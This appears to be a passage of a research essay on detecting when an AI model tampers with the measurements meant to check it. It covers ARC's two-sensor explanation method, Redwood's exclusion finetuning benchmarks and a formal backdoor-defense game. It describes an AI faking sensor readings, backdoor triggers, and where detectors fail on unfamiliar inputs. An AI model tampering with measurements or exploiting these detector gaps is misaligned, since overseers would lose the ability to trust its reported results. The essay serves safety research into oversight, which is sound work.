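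1. Consider only sets of mechanisms that explain nearly all of the training behavior, say 99.9%, including how often both sensors are on together.
2. Keep only those sets that also explain, on the new input, why each sensor is on.
3. Flag the input if any remaining set fails to imply that both sensors are on together.

Step 3 makes sense because the sets don't automatically include every logical consequence of their parts. Although two sensors that are each on are obviously both on, the sets imply this only if they contain a mechanism linking the two.

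Xu's example has five levers, each of which costs a dollar to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops a robber. The fourth switches on the first sensor and the fifth switches on the second, whether or not the diamond is there. Tampering with both sensors therefore costs two dollars, one less than building the wall.

If the AI builds the wall, step 2 forces every set to include the wall, because otherwise nothing explains why the diamond is still there to set off either sensor. The training data already force every set to include the link from the diamond to both sensors. So every remaining set implies that both sensors are on, and the detector accepts the plan even though no wall appeared in training.

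If the AI tampers, the fourth lever explains one sensor and the fifth explains the other. Because the two sensors almost never misfired together in training, a set can leave out that combination and still explain 99.9% of the behavior. Such a set doesn't imply that both sensors are on, so the detector flags the plan.

The same rule might handle the sailor. Suppose the model predicts that he will scream and that his hands will shake. Explaining either reaction means adding the submarine leak that scared him, but the link from fear to both reactions is already needed to explain the trusted stories. The girl on the roller coaster may also scream and shake, but explaining the trusted stories doesn't require any link from excitement to both reactions.

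### Doubts about the proposal

In the comments on ARC's post, a reader called Vaniver objected that in the typical important case, we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. If the AI invents a cure for cancer, for example, there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient can stay healthy for an unusual reason, as long as they appear healthy on camera for the normal one. He was more confident that the general direction was right than that the two-sensor strategy would work, and he thought anyone was unlikely to be able to say much about unfamiliar cases before solving the version of the problem that excludes them.

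One could go further and argue that false alarms would be routine. Even a robber with a new kind of drill might call for a defense that no trusted case used. The detector would accept that defense only if the model still computed something like "the diamond is still there" and predicted both sensors from that in the same way as before. A network might not represent the situation so neatly, or might use a different computation for unusual robberies. Christiano's reply gives some reason to work on the easier problem first, but it doesn't show that the harder one can be solved. It's also hard to judge how common false alarms would be, because nobody seems to have an algorithm that finds these explanations for a large network.

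Filan raised another harmless case. An AI that improves people's health or makes electronics more reliable may also make the sensors more accurate, or make the people reading them agree more often. That changes the relationship between the sensors, which the detector uses to recognize the normal reason. Xu wasn't sure what would happen. As a fallback, people could gradually make all the upgrades themselves. If they add a sixth camera, for instance, they can use the first five to verify a new trusted set and refit the detector on it. This would work for changes that people can plan, but someone must recognize beforehand that the novelty is harmless.

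ARC wrote in 2022 that it had mostly put the two-sensor approach aside until it had a better account of explanations. In 2023, Xu thought the most likely outcome was that the whole program would produce nothing. But he would have been surprised if it worked on familiar inputs and not on unfamiliar ones.

### Using an explanation to choose what to measure

An explanation can also help a more ordinary detector. The ARC talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes a plan to find features of the activations that causally explain the model's good performance on trusted data, then look for outliers in those features. A feature could be, for example, the product of three activations, so the method wouldn't have to assume that anomalies show up as simple shifts.

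This method would help with novelty that doesn't matter to the answer. If the model ignores whether a sum is in words or digits, the explanation won't include that feature and the detector won't react to it. The method would help less with features that do matter, such as the size of the numbers. Size affects how a model adds, so a good explanation probably has to include it, and unusually large numbers could still be outliers. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the method would ignore the difficulty axis only if difficulty played no part in explaining the trusted answers.

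### Exclusion finetuning

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, comes closest to a practical version of the two-sensor idea. It introduces four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. In one, the inputs are short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault. The model predicts three measurements of the vault's contents, such as the hardness of the hardest object in it.

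The trusted programs use only 29 easy templates, which never lead to successful tampering. The untrusted programs also use 76 hard templates. An untrusted program whose measurements are all positive is a "real positive" if the diamond is still there and a "fake positive" if it is gone. The real positives are off-distribution normal inputs, much like Alice's hard questions, so a detector that reacts only to unfamiliar code shouldn't be able to separate them from the fake positives.

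Exclusion finetuning tries to carry the meaning of "the diamond is there" from easy programs to hard ones:

1. Take a pretrained language model and attach one output for each measurement, plus a combined output that predicts whether all of them will be positive.
2. Train the individual outputs on all the data, trusted and untrusted.
3. Train the combined output on the trusted data and on untrusted programs with at least one negative measurement. Exclude the untrusted programs for which every measurement is positive, since nobody knows which of those are fake.
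4. On a new program, use the combined output as the score. A low score suggests tampering.

(The description in the paper's text excludes the negative programs instead. The printed formula trains the combined output on them, which is also what the argument for the method requires, since the fake positives are all among the positive programs.)

The method assumes that the model first infers whether the diamond is there and, separately, whether each measurement was tampered with. The model can then use both to predict each measurement. The combined output is never trained on examples where tampering made every measurement positive, so training may connect it only to the diamond's presence.

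But the training data doesn't force that connection. The table compares three rules that the combined output could learn. The rules give the same results on all the training data and differ only on the excluded programs.

| Rule for answering "yes" | Trusted, diamond there | Trusted, diamond gone | Untrusted, some measurement negative | Real positive (excluded) | Fake positive (excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
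| The diamond is there | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Every measurement will be positive | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is there and the program looks like a trusted one | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The method is meant to learn the first rule. The second misses all tampering. The third treats every unfamiliar program as suspicious, and it fits the training data perfectly because the combined output is never trained on an untrusted program whose correct answer is "yes". The method therefore works only if training favors the first rule, which it might do because that rule can reuse something the model has already computed.

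Roger and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imagined robot that understands how the model works on trusted inputs but nothing else. The robot looks at how the model predicted the first measurement and guesses the others. For a real positive, it recognizes the step that computes whether the diamond is there, so it expects the other measurements to be positive too. For a fake positive, it doesn't recognize how the first prediction came about, so it can't guess the rest. Roger and colleagues warn that the model might use an entirely different structure on untrusted inputs. The robot then couldn't guess the other measurements for real positives either, so harmless unfamiliar inputs would look like tampering.

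The results were mixed. They measured the AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones:

- **Diamonds:** Four techniques, apparently including exclusion finetuning, beat simple baselines such as training only on trusted data. According to the paper's text they remained well short of a probe trained on the true answers, although its summary table calls them close.
- **Generated stories about an AI with a profit target:** Exclusion finetuning performed poorly, while three other techniques beat the baselines.
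- **Text with particular properties:** Two other techniques beat the baselines, and exclusion finetuning isn't among the successes that the paper mentions.
- **Correctness of computer programs:** The simple baselines did better than exclusion finetuning.

The stories come closest to testing how the method handles misleading novelty. The trusted stories are simple and written in plain language. In the untrusted ones, the AI often profits in ways that sound like tampering, such as hacking or forgery, without deceiving the auditor. Some baselines trained on trusted data scored well below 0.5, so what they had learned from simple stories tended to give the wrong answer on complicated ones, much as in SciQ. Exclusion finetuning may have failed for a similar reason, though the small dataset (3,825 training examples) may also have contributed.

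Dirtiness probing, a cruder method, did better on the stories. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, then treats the cases that look most untrusted as tampering. It uses unfamiliarity as evidence, on the assumption that fake positives are even stranger than real ones. This worked fairly well on the diamonds, the stories and the text properties. But a probe that learns this distinction well also gives high scores to harmless untrusted cases, so a threshold set on trusted data could flag most of them.

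Another method, probing for evidence of tampering, learns from cases where the measurements contradict each other. Roger and colleagues point out that this sort of approach can't handle outsiders who try to tamper. If a robber attacks the cameras and the AI successfully defends them, the readings could have contradicted each other, just as they could have if the AI had done the tampering. The defense could then cause a false alarm.

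The diamond test also leaves out one kind of harmless case. Roger and colleagues removed programs in which the diamond is safe but some measurement would have been positive anyway, because a tampering detector and a diamond detector would disagree about them and either detector could be useful. But a real system might well produce such programs, for example if the AI protects the diamond and also puts a decoy in the vault.

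As with the quirky models, the AUROC doesn't give the false-positive rate, and Roger and colleagues say that none of their techniques produces a calibrated probe. They suggest that discarding a fixed share of the most suspicious cases might be enough in practice. That may be acceptable in training, where losing some good examples does little harm, but it doesn't help judge a single unfamiliar case.

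### A formal game without benign novelty

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned one version of the detection problem into a mathematical game. It goes as follows:

1. An attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs *D* and a function *f* that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but differs from it on at most a share ε of inputs from *D*.
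4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input from *D*, or *f*\* with the trigger, with equal probability. The defender can also draw more inputs from *D* and see the function's answers to them. It must then accept or reject.

(Here ε is the share of answers that the attacker may change, not the allowance for incomplete explanations.)

A false positive occurs when the defender rejects *f* on an ordinary input. If the defender wins with probability 1 − δ, the false-positive rate is at most 2δ, so a defender who wins 99% of the time wrongly rejects at most 2% of ordinary inputs.

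That guarantee covers only inputs from *D*, the distribution that the defender can sample. The trigger also comes from *D*, so the game covers only the row for familiar inputs in the earlier four-cell table. The game is a good test of whether a defender can find a changed process when the input itself isn't unusual. It can't measure what the defender does with harmless unfamiliar inputs, because it has none.

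With unlimited computing power, the defender can almost always win if ε is small enough compared with 1/VC. Here VC is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. To win, the defender learns from a sample of the function's answers, predicts its answer on the input in question, and repeats this with new samples. The defender rejects the input if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

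Suppose the function calls a number "large" if it is above 150, and *D* contains only numbers from 0 to 100, so every answer the defender sees is "not large". If a harmless user then enters 200, the function correctly answers "large", but a learner that copies the answer of the nearest example predicts "not large". The defender therefore rejects the input, even though the function followed its normal rule.

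Reading the function's code also wouldn't tell the defender whether calling 200 "large" is normal. The original cutoff might have been 250, and an attacker might have lowered it to 150. Both versions give the same answers on all of *D*, so the limit ε doesn't restrict the change. Adding benign novelty to the game would require a rule for what counts as normal behavior outside *D*.

Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no defender with realistic computing power can reliably win the game against every circuit of moderate size, even without this added difficulty. They find a defense for decision trees of moderate size that takes only as long as running the tree once, but it assumes that every possible input is equally likely.
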